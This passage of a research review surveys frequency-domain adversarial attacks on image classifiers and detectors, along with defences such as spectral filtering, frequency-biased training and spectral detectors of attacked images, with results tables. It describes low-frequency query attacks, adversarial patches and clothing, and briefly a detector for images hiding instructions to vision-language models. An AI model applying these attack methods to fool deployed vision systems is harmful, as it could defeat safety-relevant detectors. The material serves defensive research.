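| 24 × 24 | 56% | 48.1% |
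| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 37.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 2% | 26.5% |

The network misclassifies 12.9% of images without any attack, and the success rates seem to include these. If so, a quarter of the components is enough to cause 80% of the additional errors. Sharma and colleagues think CIFAR-10 images are too small to have a varied spectrum. Another likely reason is that perturbations against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are mostly low-frequency anyway, so the mask only restricts the attack.

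Sharma and colleagues leave open why the ImageNet defences were so weak against low-frequency perturbations. Robustness to these perturbations may be inherently difficult to achieve, or adversarial training may rarely have produced them. The network they tested was trained on images from one-step attacks, many of which were made for other networks. Adversarial training made the ImageNet networks of Maiya and colleagues more robust at every frequency, which favours the second explanation.

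### Searching with fewer queries

Low frequencies also help attackers who can only query a network. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, modified two existing attacks of this kind. The boundary attack, like the label-only attack on forged-face detectors, moves an image that the network already gets wrong towards the original in random steps. The other attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient from the network's loss on randomly altered copies. In both cases, they drew the random changes from low frequencies only. The median number of queries for an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell substantially:

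| Attack | All frequencies | Low frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, any wrong label | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| NES, a particular wrong label | 22,389 | 12,444 |

This is compatible with the finding that restricting perturbations to low frequencies doesn't help against undefended networks when the attacker has gradients. An attacker can use gradients to find an effective perturbation at any frequency, while the success of a random search depends on how common effective perturbations are. Guo and colleagues found that random noise of a given strength changed the network's answer most often when it was confined to about the lowest 1/64 of the frequency components.

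The unrestricted boundary attack made no progress against networks protected by JPEG compression at quality 75 or by a reduction to 3 bits per colour. The low-frequency version reduced the average perturbation to a mean squared error of about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, without information about which defence was in use.

### Whether low-frequency changes are visible

Sharma and colleagues conclude that a network using only low frequencies might resist imperceptible perturbations without the extra computation of adversarial training, because attackers would have to make changes that people can see. In their example images, low-frequency perturbations at 16/255 are visible, although a standing woman is still recognizable.

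This depends on how large the perturbations need to be. Converting the reported errors into grey levels allows a rough comparison on ImageNet:

| Low-frequency perturbation | Change per pixel, in grey levels | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, with gradients, undefended network | 2.1 on average | Imperceptible |
| Maiya and colleagues, PGD | At most 4 | Imperceptible |
| Guo and colleagues, queries only, JPEG or fewer colours | About 8 on average | Usually imperceptible |
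| Sharma and colleagues, contest budget | At most 16 | Visible |

Only the perturbations with the largest budget were visible, and much smaller ones can be enough to fool a network. The researchers judged visibility by inspecting the images themselves, and a proper test with viewers might give a different threshold.

Guo and colleagues also measured the effect of limiting an attack to low frequencies. With gradients and all frequencies available, the average change to the image was 1.3 grey levels. Limiting the attack to the lowest 1/64 of the components raised this to 2.1, and the attack still succeeded on every image. With only the lowest 7 by 7 components per colour, it succeeded on 56%. Restricting attackers to low frequencies therefore makes their task harder, but a 1.6-fold increase in the average change is a modest gain. The increase could be larger for a network trained on filtered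 images, since this one received the whole spectrum.

Visibility also matters only if someone is looking, and would recognise the change as an attack.

### Patches and textures

Some attackers don't try to hide the change. They hold up a printed patch or wear clothes with a special pattern so that a person detector fails to detect them. The pattern covers a limited area but can have any colours there. It often consists of large blocks of colour, which a low-pass filter leaves mostly intact.

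Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, noticed that these patterns have unusually strong detail at several scales. Their Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) uses this to blur only the suspicious parts of an image:

1. Convert the image to grey and apply up to three levels of the Haar wavelet transform.
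2. At each level, combine the horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail into one measure of strength, averaged over neighbouring positions.
3. Mark every place where the strength exceeds a threshold, which doubles from level to level.
4. Blur the marked areas and run the person detector.

ASD does this with zero, one, two and three levels, then merges the detections. Zhang and colleagues combine it with a detector that others had adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 8/255.

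They designed three adaptive attacks. The first follows the gradient through the blurring and the detector, the second also penalises strong wavelet detail, and the third keeps the patch's contrast so low that ASD never marks it. The scores below are average precision, which is 100% if the detector finds every person without false alarms. The undefended detector scored 37.0% against an ordinary patch attack.

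| Adaptive patch attack | ASD alone | ASD with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the defence | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Penalty on wavelet detail | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Low contrast | 58.8% | 92.7% |

Adversarial training removes the weakness to low-contrast patches. Its contribution varies greatly between attacks. The next table gives the score under the strongest adaptive attack of each kind, plus one attack that adds faint noise to the whole image:

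| Defence | Patch | Patch on a T-shirt | Clothing texture | Camouflage clothing | Faint noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| ASD | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% | 93.3% |
| Both | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% | 93.2% |

The complete defence averages 68.7% across the four patch and clothing attacks. The average would fall by 34 points without adversarial training and by 35 without ASD, so the two contribute about equally. ASD provides nearly all the protection against the T-shirt patch, but ASD alone does little against camouflage clothing. Adversarial training provides all the protection against faint noise, the kind of perturbation that most frequency defences target.

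Zhang and colleagues argue that the two parts leave no gap, because a pattern with weak wavelet detail must be a small perturbation. They prove only the converse, that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the detail at level $i$ changes by at most $2^i\varepsilon$. Brightening a large area evenly can change every pixel in it a lot without adding any detail inside it. ASD also misses any pattern whose brightest and darkest points differ by less than about 43 grey levels, while the adversarial training covered changes of only eight.

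The low-contrast attack, designed to exploit this gap, did little harm to the complete defence. A stronger attack may still exist. The threshold in ASD is a hard step with no useful gradient, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe a smooth approximation of it. They also report results for the penalty attack at only one strength.

The benefit also depends on the detector. With YOLOv8, a fast single-stage detector, the complete defence averaged 57.8% on the patch and clothing attacks. Zhang and colleagues report a ten-point lead over earlier defences, but their results include an earlier defence that reached 53.1% when combined with adversarial training.

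Locating the pattern seems to matter more than using frequencies. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the wavelets with a Fourier or cosine transform, which doesn't record where detail occurs, the score against the ordinary patch fell from 88.0% to about 55.5%, the same as with adversarial training alone. A defence based on JPEG scored 52.6%.

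## Training networks to rely on low frequencies

Band-limited networks ignore high frequencies, but attackers who have their gradients still fool them. Adversarially trained networks resist such attackers and also rely more on low frequencies than ordinary networks do. This shift towards low frequencies may be part of how adversarial training works, or it may be a side effect of becoming robust. If it is part of how the training works, training a network to favour low frequencies could provide some of the same benefit.

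### Low frequencies and adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks lie at lower frequencies than those that fool ordinary ones. When Yin and colleagues added random noise at only a few of the lowest frequencies, an ordinary network made less than half as many errors as an adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network made far fewer errors than the ordinary one.

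In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) measured the high-frequency content of the features in each layer of a ResNet-18. It tended to increase with depth and peaked at the end of each main stage. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had less high-frequency content overall.

Huang, Chen and Lin found a similar link between robustness and reliance on low frequencies when they changed how a classifier was trained. During adversarial training, they pulled its features towards those of a frozen diffusion model, which raised robustness. When they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, and the classifier became more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. This is only a correlation, because the replacement also changed many other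 properties of the features.

### Networks guided by brain activity

Shao, Ren and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks that an earlier study by Shao and others had found to be somewhat robust without adversarial training. Each was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 50 ImageNet categories while matching its last features to brain activity recorded as people looked at pictures. Seven networks were each trained to match activity from a different region of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that people use to recognise objects. The later the region in the chain, the better the network resisted PGD.

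The guided networks were more robust than all four control networks. One control had no guidance, one imitated random noise, and two imitated brain responses to the wrong pictures. The gain in robustness was therefore more than a general effect of extra training signals.

Shao and colleagues then estimated how much each network relied on each frequency band. They ran PGD with a budget of 4/255, kept the perturbations that changed a correct answer, and measured the share of their energy in each band. For ten networks, they compared the change in this share with the gain in robustness, both relative to the network without guidance. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two put the networks in exactly the same order:

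| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

According to Subramanian and colleagues, people depend most on the band from 28 to 56 cycles to recognise objects. The frequency profiles changed little with other budgets, a Euclidean limit or a one-step attack.

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Robustness rises steadily from early to late brain regions, so anything else that changes steadily across those regions will also correlate with it. The shares of the frequency bands also aren't independent, because they must add up to 100%.

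### Scrambling phases to change what a network uses

To find out whether these bands cause robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour them, without any brain data. They did this by phase scrambling, which makes part of the spectrum uninformative without removing its energy. Let $\phi$ be the phase of a coefficient, $\phi_r$ a random phase and $M$ a mask value between 0 and 1. The new phase is the angle of a weighted sum:

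$$\phi' = \angle\left(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

The phase stays the same when $M=1$ and becomes random when $M=0$. It can move by at most 19 degrees when $M=0.75$. The magnitudes never change. In the earlier row of four pixels, scrambling could move the stripe by one pixel but couldn't erase it. In a photograph, scrambled bands turn into meaningless texture, so a network can learn shapes only from the bands left intact.

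Shao and colleagues scrambled 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one, and left the test images alone. They trained five networks for each setting and attacked them with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255:

| Frequencies with intact phases | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, with a gradual cut-off | Similar or slightly higher |
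| 28 to 56 cycles | Clearly lower, and lower still with a strong bias |
| 28 to 56 cycles in some images, below 3.5 in others | Lower |
| All except 28 to 56 cycles | Lower |
| All except those below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

The scrambling did work as intended, since the networks' perturbations shifted towards the intact bands.

The gradual cut-offs matter because earlier studies had found that training on blurred images improves robustness. Blurring preserves part of the middle band, which might have caused the improvement. One of the masks imitates a common blur and falls to one half at about 28 cycles, so it lets through some of that band. Networks trained on the middle band alone lost robustness, though they should have been the most robust if that band were responsible.

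The case against low frequencies is less clear-cut, because favouring them helped a little. Shao and colleagues argue that it helped too little, since scrambling shifted the networks towards low frequencies much more than brain guidance had, yet produced smaller gains. When they filtered the training images instead of scrambling them, they found no gain.

Shao and colleagues conclude that a change in frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of learning features like those of the brain. Training on certain bands directs a network to where it can find information but does not determine which information it uses. This fits their finding that frequency-trained networks were hardly more similar to the brain than ordinary ones, as measured by which of 1,000 images the networks and the brain treat as alike. The researchers suspect that robustness depends more on how clearly a network's features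 separate the categories.

Robustness fell most clearly when the training images had scrambled low frequencies, which hold most of an image's energy. The networks trained on the middle band may therefore have been less robust because their training images were poor, not because they relied on that band. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that building a preference for low frequencies into the architecture might work better than teaching it through images. A fixed low-pass layer improved robustness in earlier work, but such a layer also changes the gradients that attackers use.

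None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the experiment can't rule out that low frequencies help networks that are. Several methods that add a frequency component to adversarial training can be used to test this.

### Current scores for comparison

The gains from these methods are easier to judge against the scores that adversarial training already reaches. The first four CIFAR-10 results below, and the last, come from the leaderboard of RobustBench, and the fifth from Huang, Chen and Lin. All use AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255:

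| Network | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | None | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, method of Mądry and colleagues | None | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial weight perturbation | None | 56.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.7% |
| Vision transformer with diffusion features | 50 million synthetic | 72.0% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.7% |

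The last network ranks first on RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The 75.28% score mentioned at the start of the report belongs to a modified version of the same network. An attack that works around the modification lowers that score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the modified version second.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, Huang, Chen and Lin reached 56.4% with ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. The record is probably higher, because Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already beaten the previous best by 11.4 points with a very large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of web images.

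Larger networks and more training images account for much of this progress. None of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard appears to use a frequency method.

### Weakening high frequencies inside the network

Bu and colleagues wanted to strengthen the low-frequency preference of adversarially trained networks without filtering the input, which discards detail that the network needs. Their Frequency Preference Control Module sits at the end of each main stage, where high frequencies build up. It splits the features $x$ into a low-pass filtered part $\hat x$ and the remainder, then recombines them with a weight $\alpha$:

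$$\mathrm{FPCM}(x) = \alpha\,\hat x + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat x)$$

The network learns a separate $\alpha$ for each channel, between 0.5 and 1. At $\alpha=0.75$, low frequencies pass through three times as strongly as high ones. The learned $\alpha$ averaged 0.69 in the first stage of a WideResNet and 0.77 in the third, so the weighting toward low frequencies increased with depth. Bu and colleagues also lower the filter's cut-off gradually during training, because networks tend to learn low frequencies first.

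They added the module to three kinds of adversarial training: the standard kind with PGD, TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against consistent answers on attacked ones, and AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. These are the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network and training | Without module | With module | Change in clean accuracy |
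|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 47.4% | 49.3% | −2.2 points |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.6% | 49.9% | −2.3 points |
| ResNet-18, AWP | 50.2% | 51.3% | +0.2 points |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD | 51.4% | 51.9% | +0.7 points |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 52.3% | 52.9% | −0.1 points |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 53.9% | 55.2% | −0.4 points |

The module helped every time, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Because the filter is linear, it shouldn't mask gradients, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test. But adversarial training provides nearly all of the robustness, since a network trained without it scores zero.

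Even the small gain may not come entirely from frequencies. Bu and colleagues also tried fixed values of $\alpha$, and one of them happens to be a control. At $\alpha=0.5$ the formula reduces to $x/2$, so the module halves every feature and has no frequency preference. These results are for ResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD, apparently with TRADES:

| Weight $\alpha$ | Preference | Robust accuracy |
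|---|---|---|
| No module | None | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | High frequencies, nine to one | 53.2% |
| 0.5 | None | 53.9% |
| 0.9 | Low frequencies, nine to one | 54.2% |
| Learned | Low frequencies, by channel | 54.8% |

The neutral module accounts for 1.4 of the 2.2 points gained. Perhaps halving the features changes how the network trains, or the training settings differed in some other way. The learned preference for low frequencies adds only 0.8 points, and favouring high frequencies instead loses about as much, so frequency seems to matter only slightly here.

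A stricter filter also reduces clean accuracy. When Bu and colleagues fixed the cut-off at a quarter of its widest setting, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.1% to 50.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.3%.

### Mixing the magnitudes of training images

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DAT*, tried to make networks rely on phase, regardless of frequency. They first combined the phases of attacked CIFAR-10 images with the magnitudes of the clean originals, and vice versa. The attacked phases caused more errors in an ordinary network, but the attacked magnitudes caused more in an adversarially trained one. They inferred that adversarial training teaches a network to use phase patterns that survive an attack, and that encouraging this more strongly might help further.

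Their method, Dual Adversarial Training, gives each training image a partner with the same phases but altered magnitudes:

$$|F_{\text{new}}| = \lambda\,|F_{\text{gen}}| + (1-\lambda)\,|F|, \qquad \lambda \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

A small generator network produces the magnitudes $|F_{\text{gen}}|$ and learns to make them as confusing as possible for the classifier. The classifier trains on both images and on adversarial examples of both, with a penalty if its predictions for the two images differ. Since magnitudes become unreliable during training, the classifier should learn to depend more on phase.

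Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 2.1 points on CIFAR-10. This averages five attacks, including a single gradient-sign step. Under AutoAttack, their ResNet-18 scored 51.4%, which is only 0.85 points better than the best competing method in their comparison. Tests without some of the components show where the gain comes from:

| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
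|---|---|---|
| Without altered magnitudes | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| Magnitudes mixed with those of a random image | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| Generated magnitudes, not mixed with the originals | 55.6% | 50.1% |
| Complete method, but with shared batch normalisation | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| Complete method | 57.6% | 51.4% |

Mixing in the magnitudes of a random image, the simplest version of the frequency idea, seemed to add 2.6 points under PGD but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, which is within the variation between training runs. The larger gain appeared only when the generator chose the magnitudes to confuse the classifier. That is a second form of adversarial training, and a generator that altered images in some other way might work equally well.

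The complete method keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for original and altered images, which made an even bigger difference. Without them, it scored three points lower under AutoAttack than training with no altered images, and hardly better under PGD.

### Several kinds of attack at once

An attacker can shift an image's colours by far more than a pixel budget of 8/255 allows and still leave the object recognisable. Adversarial training against both colour shifts and attacks within the pixel budget often improves resistance to one but weakens resistance to the other.

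*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) explains this conflict geometrically for small changes. Suppose the gradient $g$ of the loss must have inner product $C$ with a direction $u$ that is useful for the task. The shortest such gradient has length $C/\|u\|$. To ignore colour shifts as well, the network needs a gradient perpendicular to every colour direction, and the shortest length becomes $C/d$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance from $u$ to the space of colour directions. If $u$ lies at 45 degrees to this space, the shortest gradient is 41% longer, which makes the network more sensitive to pixel attacks.

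Pixel attacks tend to have more of their energy at high frequencies and colour attacks at low ones. Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling (TaFD) uses this to treat them separately:

1. During training, describe each type of attack by how the attacked images' brightness and colour energy is spread over the spectrum.
2. Sort the attack types into groups with similar spectra, and train a small classifier to recognise an image's group.
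3. In certain layers, multiply the spectrum of the features by a mask learned for that group.
4. Pass the result through a convolution reserved for the group, and add the output of an ordinary convolution.

Xie and colleagues tested this on seven attacks, two with pixel budgets and five on colour. For the pixel attacks, they used 100 steps of AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack. They compared TaFD with simply averaging the loss over all the attacks during training, and with RAMP, a method that balances several pixel budgets. These are the results for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, including one of the colour attacks, ACE:

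| Training | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | ACE | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| Averaged loss | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| TaFD without groups | 10.0% | 25.8% | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| TaFD without frequency masks | 15.1% | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.4% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

TaFD has the best average, 6.3 points above averaged loss. Without the frequency masks, its lead is still 3.8 points, so most of the gain comes from giving different attacks their own convolutions, although this version still uses spectra to sort the attacks. The masks add 2.5 points on average, more than half of which comes from the $\ell_2$ attack. They lower accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which most frequency defences are meant to stop.

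The comparison may overstate TaFD's advantage. Xie and colleagues retrained Dual Adversarial Training on the same seven attacks, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack was 0.2% with one network and 33.5% with another. This gap suggests that some of the competing methods were poorly tuned. TaFD also had six groups for seven attacks and was tested only on attack types used in its training.

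Choosing a group is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so Xie and colleagues used BPDA to replace it with a smooth approximation. They also designed an adaptive attack to mislead the group classifier and the main classifier at once. The $\ell_\infty$ version misled the group classifier almost every time, yet robust accuracy didn't fall. They say this is because the attack's two goals interfere with each other. That interference makes the attack a weak test, since an attacker could instead target each of the six groups in turn and keep the most harmful result. A gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, would also be a useful check.

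### The price in fog and low contrast

A network that relies more on low frequencies should have more trouble with ordinary disturbances at those frequencies, such as fog or a loss of contrast. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast.

They also tested networks of their own. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training and one had a low-pass filter in front of it during both training and testing. The accuracies for fog, contrast, blur and noise are averages over several levels of severity:

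| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

Adversarial training helped with blur and noise, which mainly affect high frequencies, and hurt in fog. The loss from low contrast was much smaller than in the earlier study. The adversarially trained network was already nine points worse on clean images, and it lost ten more at low contrast, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. The harm is clearer in fog, where the adversarially trained network lost 15 points and the ordinary one lost six.

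The low-pass filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses without adversarial training. Relying on low frequencies therefore seems to affect how networks respond to fog, blur and noise, even though it adds little robustness to adversarial attacks.

Frequency doesn't fully explain these corruptions either. The network trained on noise with fog's spectrum, described earlier, did worse than the ordinary network at every severity of fog. Even in the mildest fog, its accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 96.1% for the ordinary network. Yin and colleagues suspect that it is harder to train a network to ignore low frequencies than high ones.

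AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mixture of image transformations, gave better results. It reached 94.6% in fog and 95.3% at low contrast, even without the transformations that change brightness and contrast. Its average over all corruptions was 86.1%, the highest of the methods compared in full.

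## Detecting adversarial images from their spectra

A designer can also leave the classifier unchanged and give the spectrum to a separate detector, which flags images that are probably adversarial. The classifier still takes pixels as input and keeps its accuracy, except on clean images that the detector wrongly rejects. The decision tree that Liao and colleagues trained on cosine coefficients is one such detector.

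### SpectralDefense

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, built detectors for VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The simplest one, InputMFS (for "magnitude Fourier spectrum"), needs no access to the network:

1. Attack every test image that the network classifies correctly, and pair each successful attack with its clean original. CIFAR-10 gives about 8,000 pairs.
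2. Apply the DFT to each colour channel and list the 3,072 magnitudes.
3. Train logistic regression on 80% of the data to separate attacked from clean images, and test it on the rest.

The stronger version sends the image through VGG-16 and applies the DFT to the feature maps of several layers. It then classifies the image using either the magnitudes (LayerMFS) or the phases (LayerPFS) of the resulting spectra.

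Each of five attacks had its own detectors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD, and BIM (PGD without the random start) could change each pixel by at most 0.03, about 8/255. DeepFool and C&W search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Each score below is an AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

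| Attack | CIFAR-10: InputMFS | LayerMFS | LayerPFS | CIFAR-100: InputMFS | LayerMFS | LayerPFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 100% | 99.3% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 94.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 80.3% | 92.2% | 62.3% | 91.0% | 84.4% |
| C&W | 56.1% | 77.7% | 93.3% | 54.8% | 93.0% | 84.0% |

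InputMFS detected nearly all the attacks that use a fixed perturbation budget but did little better than guessing against the other two. The phases of the input image did not help detect any of the attacks.

The layer detectors did much better against DeepFool and C&W, but the Fourier transform may contribute little to this. Against DeepFool, the AUC rose from 62.1% with magnitudes from the first layers to 94.8% with those from the last. By the last layers, VGG-16 has shrunk a CIFAR-10 image to maps of 2 by 2 values or a single value, so the transform does almost nothing. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the last layers may simply show that two labels score almost equally. An older detector that uses layer outputs without a Fourier transform scored 84.6% against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and 95.3% on CIFAR-100, where it beat both layer detectors.

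Harder and colleagues also tested detectors on attacks they had not seen in training. InputMFS scored at least 97.3% when trained on one fixed-budget attack and tested on another. LayerPFS scored about 90% when trained on DeepFool and tested on C&W, and vice versa, but LayerMFS trained on C&W scored 33.1% on DeepFool, worse than guessing. They don't report results for detectors trained on fixed-budget attacks and tested on DeepFool and C&W, which would be the harder test.

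To find out which frequencies matter, they gave the detector only a quarter of the spectrum's range at a time:

| Part of the range, 0 to 32 | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 53.8% | 50.3% |
| 8 to 16 | 98.0% | 60.9% |
| 16 to 24 | 98.5% | 62.6% |
| 24 to 32 | 59.0% | 50.7% |

They conclude that attacks mainly affect middle frequencies. But if they divided the DFT's raw output, the two middle quarters contain the highest frequencies and the two outer quarters the lowest. This reading would explain why the scores come in matching pairs and would agree with the other studies of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

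### Smaller perturbations and larger images

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, varied the budget. They ran AutoAttack against undefended networks and gave the magnitude spectra of the images to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees:

| Budget | CIFAR-10: attack success | Missed by detector | ImageNet: attack success | Missed by detector |
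|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 100% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 99.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 96.9% | 42.0% |

On ImageNet, an attacker could thus reduce the maximum change per pixel to one grey level (1/255), still fool the classifier on almost every image and escape detection 44% of the time. The table also leaves out false alarms, which make the detector even weaker than this suggests. If half the test images were clean, the reported F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, imply that the ImageNet detector flagged about 29% of clean images at 8/255 and about 55% at 1/255. At 1/255 it flagged 56% of attacked images, so it did no better than chance.

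In a follow-up, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The input detector missed no PGD or AutoAttack images, but it missed 53% of DeepFool images and 43% of C&W images. Using magnitudes from the feature maps barely helped, still missing 47% and 41%. The layer detectors' success on VGG-16 therefore didn't carry over to this network, at least for magnitudes.

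AutoAttack tests whether a classifier has adversarial examples within a perturbation budget, and it isn't designed to evade detection. Lorenz and colleagues nevertheless argue that it is unrealistically strong at 8/255, because a simple detector catches the images it produces.

Adding more features didn't solve the problem of small perturbations. Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, gave a small convolutional network the magnitudes, the phases and a map of local entropy, which measures how disordered the pixels are around each point. Its accuracy was:

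| Images | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 98.8% | 96.7% | 51.8% | 50.7% |

Relative to the image, the perturbations C&W needed on ImageNet were only about a fifteenth as large as those it needed on CIFAR-10, which is probably why the detector failed on ImageNet.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report much better results against C&W with a newer detector. It summarises an image in 51 numbers, nine from its Fourier spectrum and most of the rest from changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. When trained and tested on the same attack, their best classifier was at least 99.5% accurate, including on C&W. On unseen attacks, their three classifiers' accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%.

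The C&W result is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The extra features may help a lot, or this version of C&W may have made larger changes. The clean and attacked images may also have differed in a way unrelated to the attack, such as file format.

Yang and colleagues offer a proof that attacked and clean images are linearly separable, but it assumes that the attack moves the features far enough. It also constructs a separate dividing line for each pair of images, while a detector needs one line that works for all of them.

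Another recent detector looks for a different kind of attack. Software often enlarges and sharpens an image (super-resolution) before classifying it, and an attacker can hide the attack in the weights of the enlarging network. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, average the squared magnitudes at each distance from the centre of the spectrum. This gives 256 numbers, which they pass to a set of decision trees. They compared this with InputMFS on three enlarging networks:

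| Attacked network | New detector | InputMFS | New detector, network not in training | InputMFS, network not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 92.6% | 95.4% | 56.4% | 64.9% |
| EDSR | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| SwinIR | 99.7% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 84.4% |

These scores are AUCs. When SRCNN was left out of training, the new detector labelled every attacked SRCNN image as clean. The attacks on EDSR and SwinIR strengthen the highest frequencies, while the attack on SRCNN weakens most of them. Training on attacked images from all three networks fixed the problem, but a defender can't do this for a network that nobody has attacked yet.

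Researchers also disagree about how attacks change an image's spectrum. In *DE-FIVE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) look for images that carry hidden instructions to a vision-language model. They combine the ratio of high- to low-frequency energy with the entropy of the spectrum, and add a second test based on the model's image features. They expect attacks to weaken high frequencies, whereas Yang and colleagues expect attacks to strengthen them.

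*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* detects adversarial images without specifying what trace an attack leaves. It blurs each image with a low-pass filter and flags the image if its CLIP features change too much. This method will probably miss perturbations that survive the blur, such as the low-frequency ones that Wani and colleagues found effective against another model.

### Why standard attacks leave a trace

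PGD follows the gradient, so its perturbations are strongest at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that the perturbations' frequencies closely matched the network's sensitivity. In networks trained to be most sensitive to middle frequencies, the perturbations moved there too. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that white-box attacks adapt to whichever band a network is sensitive to. The spectral trace an attack leaves therefore depends on both the attack and the network, and a detector trained on attacks against one network may fail on attacks against another.

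The trace is also large because fixed-budget attacks are not designed to make the perturbation smaller than the budget allows. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, while C&W needed an average of only 0.169 against one undefended network. By Parseval's identity, the first perturbation changes the unscaled coefficients by a root mean square of 256 and the second by about 25.

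So a detector can work well against standard attacks while the classifier stays as easy to fool as before. Detection that works against every attack is a much stronger claim. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector for budget $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a robust classifier for budget $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly attacked image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

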